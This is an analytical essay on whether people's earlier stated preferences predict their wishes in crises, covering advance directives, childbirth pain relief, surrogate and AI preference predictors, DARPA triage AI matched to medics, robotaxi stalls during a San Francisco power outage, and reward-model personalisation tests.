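The gap between the two figures depends on why answers change. The table assumes a yes-or-no question on which 10% of patients give a different answer the second time. In one case, these patients have changed their minds, and they keep each new view until they change it again. In the other, each patient has a settled view, but about 5% of her answers misstate it by mistake.

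| Assessments | Real changes: changed at least once | Real changes: latest answer differs from first | Slips: changed at least once | Slips: latest answer differs from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 27% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 47% | 37% | 32% | 10% |

If the changes are real, the first directive is wrong for 37% of patients by the seventh assessment, but if they are slips, it is as good as a new one. It is unclear from Murali and colleagues' results which is closer to the truth. They found no more change in longer studies, which suggests slips. They found somewhat more in studies with longer gaps between assessments, which suggests real changes, but that result could easily be due to chance.

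The figure of 10 studies out of 25 should also be treated with some caution. Two of the 10 came from the same trial of heart-failure patients, and the reviewers used the highest estimate of change when a study gave several. But a few studies counted patients who dropped out as having stable preferences.

Patients in Murali and colleagues' review tended to change their treatment preferences when their health, mood or understanding of their prognosis changed. In one study, those who misunderstood their illness were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Their values may have stayed the same. According to Shalowitz and colleagues, many Americans want life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of returning them to a state of health they find acceptable. A patient who follows this rule will accept treatment when her doctor puts the chance at 5% and refuse it when he puts it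 at 0.5%. If her directive records only that she accepted, it will be out of date after the bad news. Recording the rule would avoid this problem.

Most studies of end-of-life preferences ask whether people would accept particular treatments. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, examined 39 studies and found that 26 of the 48 preference measures in them were about particular treatments. Few studies looked at what mattered most to patients, so they can seldom show whether a preference changed because the person's values changed or because their circumstances did. The studies also included few people over 80, though this group is among the most likely to need an advance directive.

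Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, which would make a refusal safer to act on. But one study in the later review found that patients who had wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals.

Even if a patient's wishes stay the same, they are no help in a crisis if the hospital has recorded them wrongly. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records agreed with their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. In hospitals like those, correcting the records might do more good than further research on whether preferences are stable.

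### Pain relief before and during childbirth

People who are calm and comfortable tend to underestimate how much pain or fear will change what they want. People in pain wrongly expect to keep wanting what they want now. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. It also distorts judgements about others, so a doctor who feels fine may give a patient too little pain relief.

Childbirth is a useful test, because women know roughly when it will happen and can say beforehand whether they want anaesthesia. In a small study published in 1984, the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women about this before, during and after labour. A month before the birth and in early labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. Once labour became active, their preferences shifted suddenly towards avoiding the pain. A month after the birth, their preferences tended to shift back.

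In *Initial Preference for Labor Without Neuraxial Analgesia and Actual Use*, Kpéa, Bonnet and colleagues (2015) used a much larger French survey to study women at low risk of a caesarean who gave birth vaginally. Of the 1,835 who had initially wanted to do without an epidural or a similar injection near the spine, 52% ended up having one.

The empathy gap probably explains only some of these changes. Women who received oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions, were 2.4 times as likely to have the injection as those who didn't, after adjusting for other factors. They may have faced a more painful labour than they had planned for. Women in hospitals with an anaesthetist always on site were 1.4 times as likely to have it. Having an anaesthetist on site doesn't make labour more painful, so availability must have mattered too. The survey also took place after the birth, when some women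 may have misremembered what they had first wanted.

Even when a woman clearly changes her mind, we may not know which preference she endorses. Pennell, Salo-Coombs and colleagues (2011), in *Anesthesia and analgesia-related preferences and outcomes of women who have birth plans*, followed 63 women. More than half had asked in writing to avoid an epidural, but 65% of all the women had one, and over 90% of those later said they were pleased. Following every plan to the letter would probably have served many of these women badly. But those who were pleased include women who had wanted an epidural all along, and 29% of the births were caesareans, which normally require anaesthesia. A woman can also be glad she had an epidural and still hope to manage without one next time, which would fit Christensen-Szalanski's results.

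Stress in the laboratory experiments had little average effect on people's values, but it came from ice water, which had nothing to do with the choices they were making. A woman in labour is deciding about the pain itself. End-of-life decisions are similar, and people's feelings about them can change fast. Murali and colleagues cite a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions.

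### How well relatives guess

Researchers test surrogates by giving a patient imagined scenarios and separately asking a relative to predict her answers. Shalowitz and colleagues report that surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than the next of kin the law would have assigned, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

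Discussing treatment beforehand had no clear benefit in those 16 studies. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, likewise concludes that advance planning does not easily improve a partner's accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies of imagined dementia and other brain disease, in which median agreement was 71%. Some of these studies did find a benefit. In one, relatives predicted better after hearing the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Perhaps the content of the conversation matters more than simply having one.

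Raw accuracy can make surrogates look better than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs who considered four choices after an imagined stroke. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at best 0.18, not far above guessing. The published counts can be used to compare surrogates with a rule that gives everyone the most popular answer.

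| Clot-dissolving drug, or… | Surrogates right | Most popular answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| A trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 58% |

The rule is more accurate every time, but it was chosen with knowledge of what most of these patients wanted. Shalowitz and colleagues ran a fairer test with a rule based on US national surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates, who had known the patient for decades, were right 78.4% of the time.

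Some of the surrogates' apparent errors may come from the patients' inconsistency. If a patient's answers depart from her settled view 10% of the time, a surrogate who judged that view perfectly would still match only 90% of her answers. A surrogate who matched 68% would be right about her settled view 72.5% of the time. These figures also measure only agreement with what the patient says while she is well, so they don't account for her mistakes about how she will feel later. A surrogate who matched her every answer would share all those mistakes.

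### What predictors add

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used data that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the person's own partner. The best was right 70.6% of the time, which is a useful improvement but still means a wrong answer for about three people in ten.

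Language models have reached similar accuracy with little information. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted about 70% of people's choices between hypothetical treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. If that pattern holds generally, adding more answers of the same kind would soon stop improving predictions.

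Some personal agents have scored higher. These agents try to match the patient, unlike triage systems that developers match to a medic. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train a language model as their proxy. Participants told the model their preferences and considered resuscitation in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. The agents and their users agreed on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). Another agent, reported in August 2026, learned from medical dilemmas and reached 81.7%, but that study had only 12 patient-surrogate pairs.

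Both agents in these small studies learned from material about medical choices, so they resemble a flexible advance directive more than a model of someone's routine behaviour. The studies don't show that an agent could work out the same answers from everyday life. Agents like these may still be useful, since six of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Even so, some wanted a human to sign off on the agent's choices.

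*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of a predictor. They thought surrogates should decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no hospital had successfully put a predictor into practice as of October 2025. It attributes this to designers trying to reproduce a general directive, when staff in a brain-injury unit, for example, need help with particular decisions at particular times.

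### Whether a digital footprint contains the answer

The most ambitious proposal is to train a language model further on one patient's emails, messages, posts and purchases, so that it answers as she would have. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a personalised predictor cannot do what its supporters want. If these records contain evidence of what the patient would choose, doctors and relatives should read it themselves. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible guess based on other people.

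Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and has left no directive. Life support might keep her alive, but completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long, serious exchange with a close friend, Alice had written that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed like that. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message itself, with its date and context. If Alice had never mentioned illness, the model would still produce an answer, possibly one that sounded like her.

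Cases with mixed evidence are harder. Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she confided doubts to a friend, while telling her family what they expected to hear. Marchegiani argues that the model would tend to repeat the view Alice had expressed more often, even if she no longer held it. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would show the family Alice's own statements on both sides, with dates and sources, so they could weigh the evidence themselves. She accepts that this would expose more of Alice's private life, and her friends' lives, than a one-line prediction.

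Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a predictor could improve on current practice without being certain. Surrogates are often wrong about what patients want and find the task distressing, and some patients have no surrogate. The predictor would normally advise the people deciding, not replace them. Earp and colleagues also cite a language model that used interviews to predict people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani objects that this model had access to the interview when it answered, whereas the proposed predictor would have only the information its parameters retained from training.

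Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which many weak clues add up. Suppose Alice's messages contain five independent clues, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse life support as from someone who would accept it. If the odds start even, one clue raises the chance of refusal to 60%, which doesn't settle the question. All five together raise it to 88%. A search tool would find no decisive message to show, but a prediction based on all five clues would be informative.

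Marchegiani could reply that the figure of 1.5 must come from studying other people, so the prediction would not rest on Alice's own values. This is true, but Alice's sister also relies on experience of other people when she interprets an ambiguous message. The arithmetic also depends on the clues being independent. Five repetitions of a church's teaching to the same relatives are closer to one clue than to five, and a model that counted them separately would make the mistake that Marchegiani predicts.

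Her point about missing evidence seems right, and it matters most for routine data. A record of Alice's shopping may be no better a guide to her wishes about life support than the commuter's mornings are to behaviour in smoke. If so, a predictor should either give no personal answer or give the figure for people in general and label it as such.

Earp and colleagues' argument supports building and testing a predictor, but not yet using one. They expect personal data to improve accuracy, possibly by a lot, but no large test has shown this for medical choices. Their main proposed test compares predictions with healthy people's answers about imagined illness, so a model would score well for reproducing the hot-cold gap. They also suggest questioning people shortly before they lose capacity and again after they recover, which would be a better test. But the second round would include only patients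 whose treatment worked, and they may be more grateful for it than the others would have been.

The two proposals can be combined fairly easily. Earp and colleagues describe a predictor that supports its answer by citing an email John wrote in 1990, after a friend's father had a stroke. A system that searched the archive, showed what it found and then gave a probability would meet most of Marchegiani's objections. Researchers should still test whether the quotations help, since relatives who have talked to the patient about treatment often predict no better than those who haven't.

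### When the earlier and present wishes conflict

Better prediction cannot help when a patient's past and present wishes are both known but conflict. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, remembered very little but seemed remarkably happy, and she enjoyed painting, music and peanut-butter sandwiches. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years before, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might develop.

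Dworkin thought they should respect Margo's earlier judgement. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole is good by her own standards. Treating Margo would serve her experiential interests. But she could no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier judgement on that question still stood, and ignoring it would violate her autonomy.

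The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives too much weight to a healthy person's guess about life with dementia. People who sign such documents seldom know what dementia will be like for them, and once they have it they can't revise the document to reflect what they have learned. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. Following Margo's earlier instructions would also deprive her of the painting and sandwiches she enjoys now.

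The evidence on the empathy gap and on changing prognoses supports Dresser's first point, but how much that point counts depends on who wrote the document. A woman who had nursed her mother through ten years of Alzheimer's would have a much better idea of what she was refusing. Dresser's last point doesn't depend on ignorance, so experience wouldn't answer it. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska adds that many people with dementia can still value things, not just enjoy them, which would give their present wishes more authority than Dworkin allowed. Earp and colleagues mainly want to recover a patient's earlier preferences, but they also say that staff should ask about her current ones as far as she can express them.

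Most medical emergencies are easier than Margo's case. A patient in a deep coma has no present wishes that could conflict with her directive. A woman in labour usually does have present wishes, and she can still understand her options and choose between them, so staff should follow what she says now. Severe pain is a good reason to want an epidural, and wanting one doesn't mean her judgement has failed.

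Sometimes people ask others to ignore their later wishes. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Someone with bipolar disorder may write, while well, that staff should treat her during a manic episode even if she refuses. Her instruction has several advantages over Margo's because she may have been through mania before, can describe how it begins, and expects to recover and judge whether the treatment was right. If she regrets it, she can revoke the instruction.

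The danger is that someone else has to decide when the instruction applies. A doctor could override an ordinary disagreement by calling it mania. A patient might also be overruled when she has a new and sensible reason to refuse, such as a side effect she didn't know about when she wrote the document. Agreeing on specific signs in advance would reduce both risks but not remove them.

People have much less experience to guide them in a fire. Suppose the commuter tells her assistant that if she ever escapes from a burning station, it must talk her out of going back for anyone. She has never faced that choice and may never face it more than once. If she does turn back, she may be acting on an impulse she would regret, or she may have discovered only then how much a stranger's life matters to her.

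## Triage AI matched to individual medics

Military researchers ask medics which casualties they would help first, then build AI systems that choose as each medic would. This resembles an advance directive, which records a patient's wishes before a crisis, but it records the preferences of the person giving treatment. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the In the Moment programme for this purpose in 2023. The programme covers decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly correct. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), programme manager Matt Turek says he expects the work to support both systems that decide alone and systems that a human can override.

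Few medics have handled enough mass-casualty events for anyone to learn their priorities from their past decisions. Asking medics in advance about imagined casualties avoids this problem, but it works only if their answers are a good guide to what they would do with real casualties, or at least to what they would want done.

### From dilemmas to a profile

The researchers begin with attributes, which are tendencies on which equally skilled medics may differ. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested four:

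- Merit focus is how far a medic's priorities depend on whether patients are to blame for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far she favours members of her own unit.
- Personal safety is how much she protects herself when treating someone would be dangerous.
- Search or stay is how readily she looks for more casualties instead of treating the ones she has.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that tests something close to merit focus. A car has injured a thief and a person who was trying to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse, and the medic must decide who to treat. If she chooses the thief, she may still care about blame, but not enough to outweigh the difference in injuries. Researchers need many such dilemmas, with larger and smaller differences in injuries, to work out how much weight she gives to blame.

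Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per medic in each scenario. One of their early trials used only about 12 for each attribute. Suppose a medic would save the larger number of people in 70% of dilemmas. An estimate based on 12 questions could easily fall anywhere in the range 44–96%, while 40 questions would narrow that range to 56–84%.

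Cohn and colleagues turn each medic's answers into a probability distribution and measure how much it differs from the AI system's. This comparison can miss disagreements. If a medic favours the blameless patient in half of the dilemmas, and the system favours that patient only in the other half, their distributions could be identical even though they disagree in every dilemma.

The method also assumes that attributes are stable. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible. She may start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the more critical ones once enough others are safe. Her choices change because her circumstances do, while her values stay the same. This distinction is reasonable, but researchers could also use it to explain away a real change of values under pressure. To test the assumption, they would have to write down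 beforehand what each profile predicts in each situation.

### Setting a language model to match

Hu, Ray and colleagues published the programme's first triage dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). Its 62 scenarios cover six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing with current patients, moral desert (rewarding good conduct and punishing bad) and utilitarianism. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels.

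To match a target, Hu and colleagues described the attribute in the language model's instructions and told the model to choose as someone high or low on that attribute would. They then added a vote in which the model answered five times with the intended instruction and five times with the opposite one, and each answer in the second set counted against the option chosen.

Suppose the model tends to treat the thief whatever its instructions. When told to weigh moral desert heavily, it picks him three times and the other person twice. When told to ignore moral desert, it picks him all five times. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the thief 3 − 5 = −2 and the other person 2 − 0 = 2, so the system treats the other person. This voting corrects for the model's general leaning, but it can also turn a slight shift into a firm decision.

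The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target, averaged over high and low targets.

| Model | No instruction | Attribute described | Described, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Falcon 7B | 50% | 48% | 48% |

The first column must be 50% because a model with no instruction gives the same answers for both targets, and every answer that matches the high target misses the low one. The other columns show how well each model follows a written description of a value. They don't show that it can match a real medic, because the researchers supplied the "correct" answers themselves.

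ALIGN is open-source software for comparing such systems side by side. Ravichandran and colleagues used it to test four general-purpose models on the same triage scenarios. Given only a description, these models matched 66% to 75% of targets. The best version of Kaleido, a model built to judge which values are relevant to a choice, reached 83%. Current models would probably follow the descriptions better.

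In the thief example, an uninstructed Mistral model treated the thief because his injuries were worse. When told to give weight to moral desert, it treated the other person, who had more "moral merit". The benchmark counts the second answer as correct for that target, so a system can improve its score by departing from the usual medical priority.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later design from the company that built these systems. A language model scores how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose score is closest to the medic's own. Suppose a medic's merit focus is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the thief and the other person have similar wounds, treating the thief might score 0.3 and treating the other person 0.7, so the system picks the other person. If the thief is bleeding to death and the other person has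 a broken wrist, only someone very concerned with blame would leave the thief until last. Treating the other person might now score 1 and treating the thief 0.5, so the system picks the thief. But if the language model gave the same scores as when the wounds were similar, the system would pick the other person and let the thief die.

McVay and colleagues report that their matched systems came closer to real participants' four-attribute profiles than an unmatched baseline did. This is better evidence that the method can imitate a person, at least in written dilemmas, than the 2024 benchmark.

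### Whether medics trust a system that matches them

The programme's hypothesis is that people will trust an AI system more, and delegate more to it, if it shares their priorities. In an early study of 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found that a closer match in priorities didn't significantly predict trust. Their next study used shorter scenarios and gave clearer information about injuries. This time a closer match did predict trust for decisions about how many lives to save, but not for decisions about patients' quality of life. When they rescored the same answers with a new method, it predicted trust for both. The new method may well be better, but the quality-of-life result appeared only after rescoring, so it needs to be confirmed with new data.

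McVay and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant answered dilemmas and then rated how much they trusted systems that matched them well, matched them badly or were given no target to match. The correlation between match and trust was 0.22 when the systems were matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they were matched on several, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, a system with an above-average match would get an above-average trust rating about 57% of the time.

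However, participants who had to choose between a matched system and the baseline chose the matched one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because a choice shows which system someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose medics differ in how highly they rate systems overall, with a standard deviation of one point, but each trusts the matched system 0.45 points more than the baseline. The correlation would be only 0.22, yet every medic would choose the matched system.

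The 85% figure is good evidence that participants could tell the systems apart and preferred the one that decided as they did. It also equals the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. But a medic who trusted neither system still had to pick one, so the figure doesn't show how often medics would rather make the decision themselves. It also doesn't show that the matched system gave better care.

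People may simply trust those who agree with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues ran a similar test on 263 civilians with no medical training (*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025). The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 among the 45 recruited through Amazon's MTurk and 0.15 among the 218 from Reddit. These people could hardly judge the quality of the triage, yet their trust correlated with agreement about as strongly as the medics' trust did. However, the two studies measured agreement differently.

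Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision, but their estimates suggest the opposite, if anything. The odds of higher trust were 36% lower with no explanation than with one available at the press of a button among participants who disagreed, and 10% lower among those who agreed. Neither the 36% reduction nor the difference between the two reductions was statistically significant.

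### Tests in virtual reality

Virtual reality can add some of the noise, movement and danger that a written dilemma lacks. McVay and colleagues report that medics' answers to the dilemmas predicted their behaviour in a simulated mass-casualty event, including the order in which they treated patients and their evacuation decisions. They don't give effect sizes, and with enough participants a link can be statistically significant but still too weak to predict one medic's choices.

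The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The trials covered merit, affiliation, quantity of life and potential quality of life. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants worked through scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. They also reviewed decisions from a simulated lead medic and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. This kept their opinions of AI from affecting their answers, but the trials therefore can't show whether participants would knowingly delegate to a machine. Dstl's account gives no numerical results.

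Even if medics' choices on the desktop were strongly linked to their choices in the headset, that would not show how they choose in real danger. The comparison of pictured exits with mock evacuations had the same limit. Results for the personal safety attribute are probably the most doubtful, since a medic at a screen risks nothing by choosing to stay with her patient.

### Real choices about mice

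*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment on whether people's answers to moral dilemmas predict what they do when the harm seems real. The 208 participants first answered hypothetical "trolley" dilemmas, in which they could sacrifice one person to save five. They then had to decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice be shocked. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know that.

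People's answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. They were also about twice as likely to spare the single mouse when they only imagined the choice. That difference would be fairly easy to correct if facing the real choice made everyone readier to act by the same amount. Whitehead tried a similar correction to hurricane forecasts, because people were less ready to leave. The failure to predict what people did is worse for a system that has to match an individual, because correcting the average doesn't identify who will act differently.

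The experiment replaced human victims with mice as well as making the choice real, so people may just have different views about mice and humans. If making the choice real were the problem, the trolley answers should have predicted imagined choices about mice better than real ones. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior* and found no significant difference. But a separate, smaller sample answered the imagined version, as Bostyn and Roets (2019) explain in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, so the reanalysis could have missed a difference.

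In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) object that researchers mainly use these dilemmas to compare cases. Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to save five. That contrast can reveal something about moral thinking even if neither answer predicts what a particular person would do. This is a good defence of trolley research, but it doesn't help In the Moment, which depends on differences between individuals.

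Triage dilemmas may predict behaviour better than trolley dilemmas because they describe the kind of choice the medic will face. *The Outlandish, the Realistic, and the Real* suggests that unusual scenarios may make people think in unusual ways, and triage is much more familiar to a medic than a runaway trolley is to a student. Researchers could test this by comparing medics' profiles with the order in which those medics treat real patients in emergency departments. They would need many cases with about equally urgent injuries, since otherwise medical need would explain most of the choices.

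In the mouse experiment, hypothetical answers also predicted how people felt and thought about the real decision. A person's answers to dilemmas may therefore reflect something about her values even when they don't predict her actions. *Position* (2026) describes an AI system that reasons as its user would want to if she had enough time and information. On that view, the answers a medic gives when calm could be a better target for the AI to match than her behaviour under fire. For example, a medic who says she would stay with a patient and then runs may wish that she had stayed.

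But calm people can also misjudge what they will want, as the evidence from childbirth showed. If the system directs other people, a further problem is that a medic's score for personal safety doesn't distinguish her willingness to accept great danger herself from her willingness to order a frightened 19-year-old to accept it.

### Matching the medic and serving the patient

The best argument for matching is that triage sometimes requires a value judgement. An unmatched language model also has leanings, but nobody on the battlefield chose them. If two patients are equally urgent and only one can be treated, following a trusted medic's priorities seems better than following whatever priorities the model learned in training.

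The argument is much weaker when medical need does determine who should be treated first. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A system that copied a medic's strong affiliation focus might put a lightly wounded member of her unit ahead of a dying enemy soldier. That choice would match hers but break the rule, and it wouldn't be acceptable just because some experts would make it too.

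Cohn and colleagues warn that a system matched to someone who puts great weight on quality of life could give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities, and they want professional standards to limit personalisation. Copying one medic's preferences across many systems also increases the number of people a bias can affect. One medic may treat a few dozen casualties in a disaster, and colleagues with other priorities will treat the rest. If every unit used a system matched to her, the same kinds of patients would be given lower priority in all of them.

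*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision to delegate to a system should depend on how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take, as well as on its values. Suppose 90 of 100 triage decisions depend on medical judgement and ten on values. One system gets 80% of the medical decisions right and matches the medic on all ten value decisions, so she would approve of 82 decisions. Another gets 90% of the medical decisions right and matches her on only five value decisions, so she would approve of 86. She would do better to delegate to the second system, even though its values are further from hers.

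None of the four attributes covers what the patient wants. McVay and colleagues list, as a possible future use, decision support that helps patient advocates bring patients' priorities into medical decisions. A simpler first step would be to show the systems' choices to soldiers who might one day be casualties and ask which system they would want treating them, without telling them which patient they would be.

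## Acting when learned preferences may not apply

Triage systems learn from questions about emergencies, but most AI systems learn from ordinary conditions and must still act in rare situations. Driverless taxis are a well-documented example. They don't learn individual passengers' preferences, but their developers must decide in advance how much delay to accept for a little extra caution, and a balance that works on ordinary days can be wrong in an emergency.

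### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In uncertain cases, the software may send remote staff a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first account of the outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

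Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) responds on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

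| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals detected |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
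| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time |

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that evening, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many more because staff were busy.

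Some later accounts overstate how many cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo also points out that traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four dark signals the cars crossed.

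### Perception, procedure or values

A self-driving car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to recognise the situation, followed a bad procedure, or given too little weight to letting the ambulance pass, and each of these failures needs a different fix.

The cars' perception seems to have worked fairly well. Waymo told the commission that its cars can confidently recognise dark signals "in most contexts". The 7,000 crossings support this, though Waymo is the only source for that number.

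The procedure clearly failed. Waymo had set up its confirmation requests during early deployment, when it had fewer cars. They worked in smaller outages, but this time hundreds of cars needed answers from the same staff. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, called it an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. There had been a warning in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

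The backlog doesn't explain every problem. Firefighters had to move the car at the substation more than two hours before requests surged, and Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours, so that car may have had a different problem. Suspending the service also didn't clear the streets quickly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology. Staff who treat each car as a separate case may struggle with a jam in which one car has to move before the next can.

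It is harder to say whether values also failed. On a normal evening, a car that waits ten seconds for confirmation barely delays anyone, so a procedure that ignores other people's delay looks harmless. During the power cut, the same procedure acted as if delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes didn't matter. The software might have given the ambulance a high weight but had no way to act on it, or it might have had no such weight. Records of what each car detected and which actions its software evaluated could show which happened. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose even how long stopped cars had blocked traffic.

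After that hearing, city supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, KQED, 2026). Staff had answered promptly on routine days, so there had been little sign of the problem.

### Reward models on unfamiliar requests

Traffic law specifies what a car must do when a traffic light is out, but a personal agent has no such rule for what its user wants and often relies on a reward model's scores instead. Recent tests suggest that these models are unreliable even in everyday cases that differ somewhat from their training.

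In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four answers that differed in style. For each answer, they wrote a request that made it the best of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a community workshop calls for a casual one. The best model ranked the right answer above a given alternative 70% of the time and put it first among all four at most 49% of the time. Guessing would score 50% and 25%. The models often missed the user's preference even though the request effectively stated it.

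*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used preferences that weren't evident from the request. Each pair of answers contained one that met a particular user's needs and one written to ignore them. The best score in any subject area was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash. Models fine-tuned for personalisation did worse, at 49% to 68%, although Ma and colleagues had to adapt them to a dataset with only one question per user.

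By default the test gave the models no information about the user, so a score of 76% may be weak evidence of personalisation. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance scores to overlap between personal needs and what people want in general. Another reason may be that the preferred answers were better overall. On questions about society and culture, human judges rated them 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Adding the user's raw history to a standard reward model made its judgements worse, because such models have not learned to use it.

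The format of a test can also exaggerate how much performance drops in new cases. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) reports that reward models scored about 20 points lower on its new test, which uses previously unseen human prompts, than on the original RewardBench. But the new test mostly asks for the best of four answers instead of the better of two, which lowers scores even if a model judges answers equally well on both tests.

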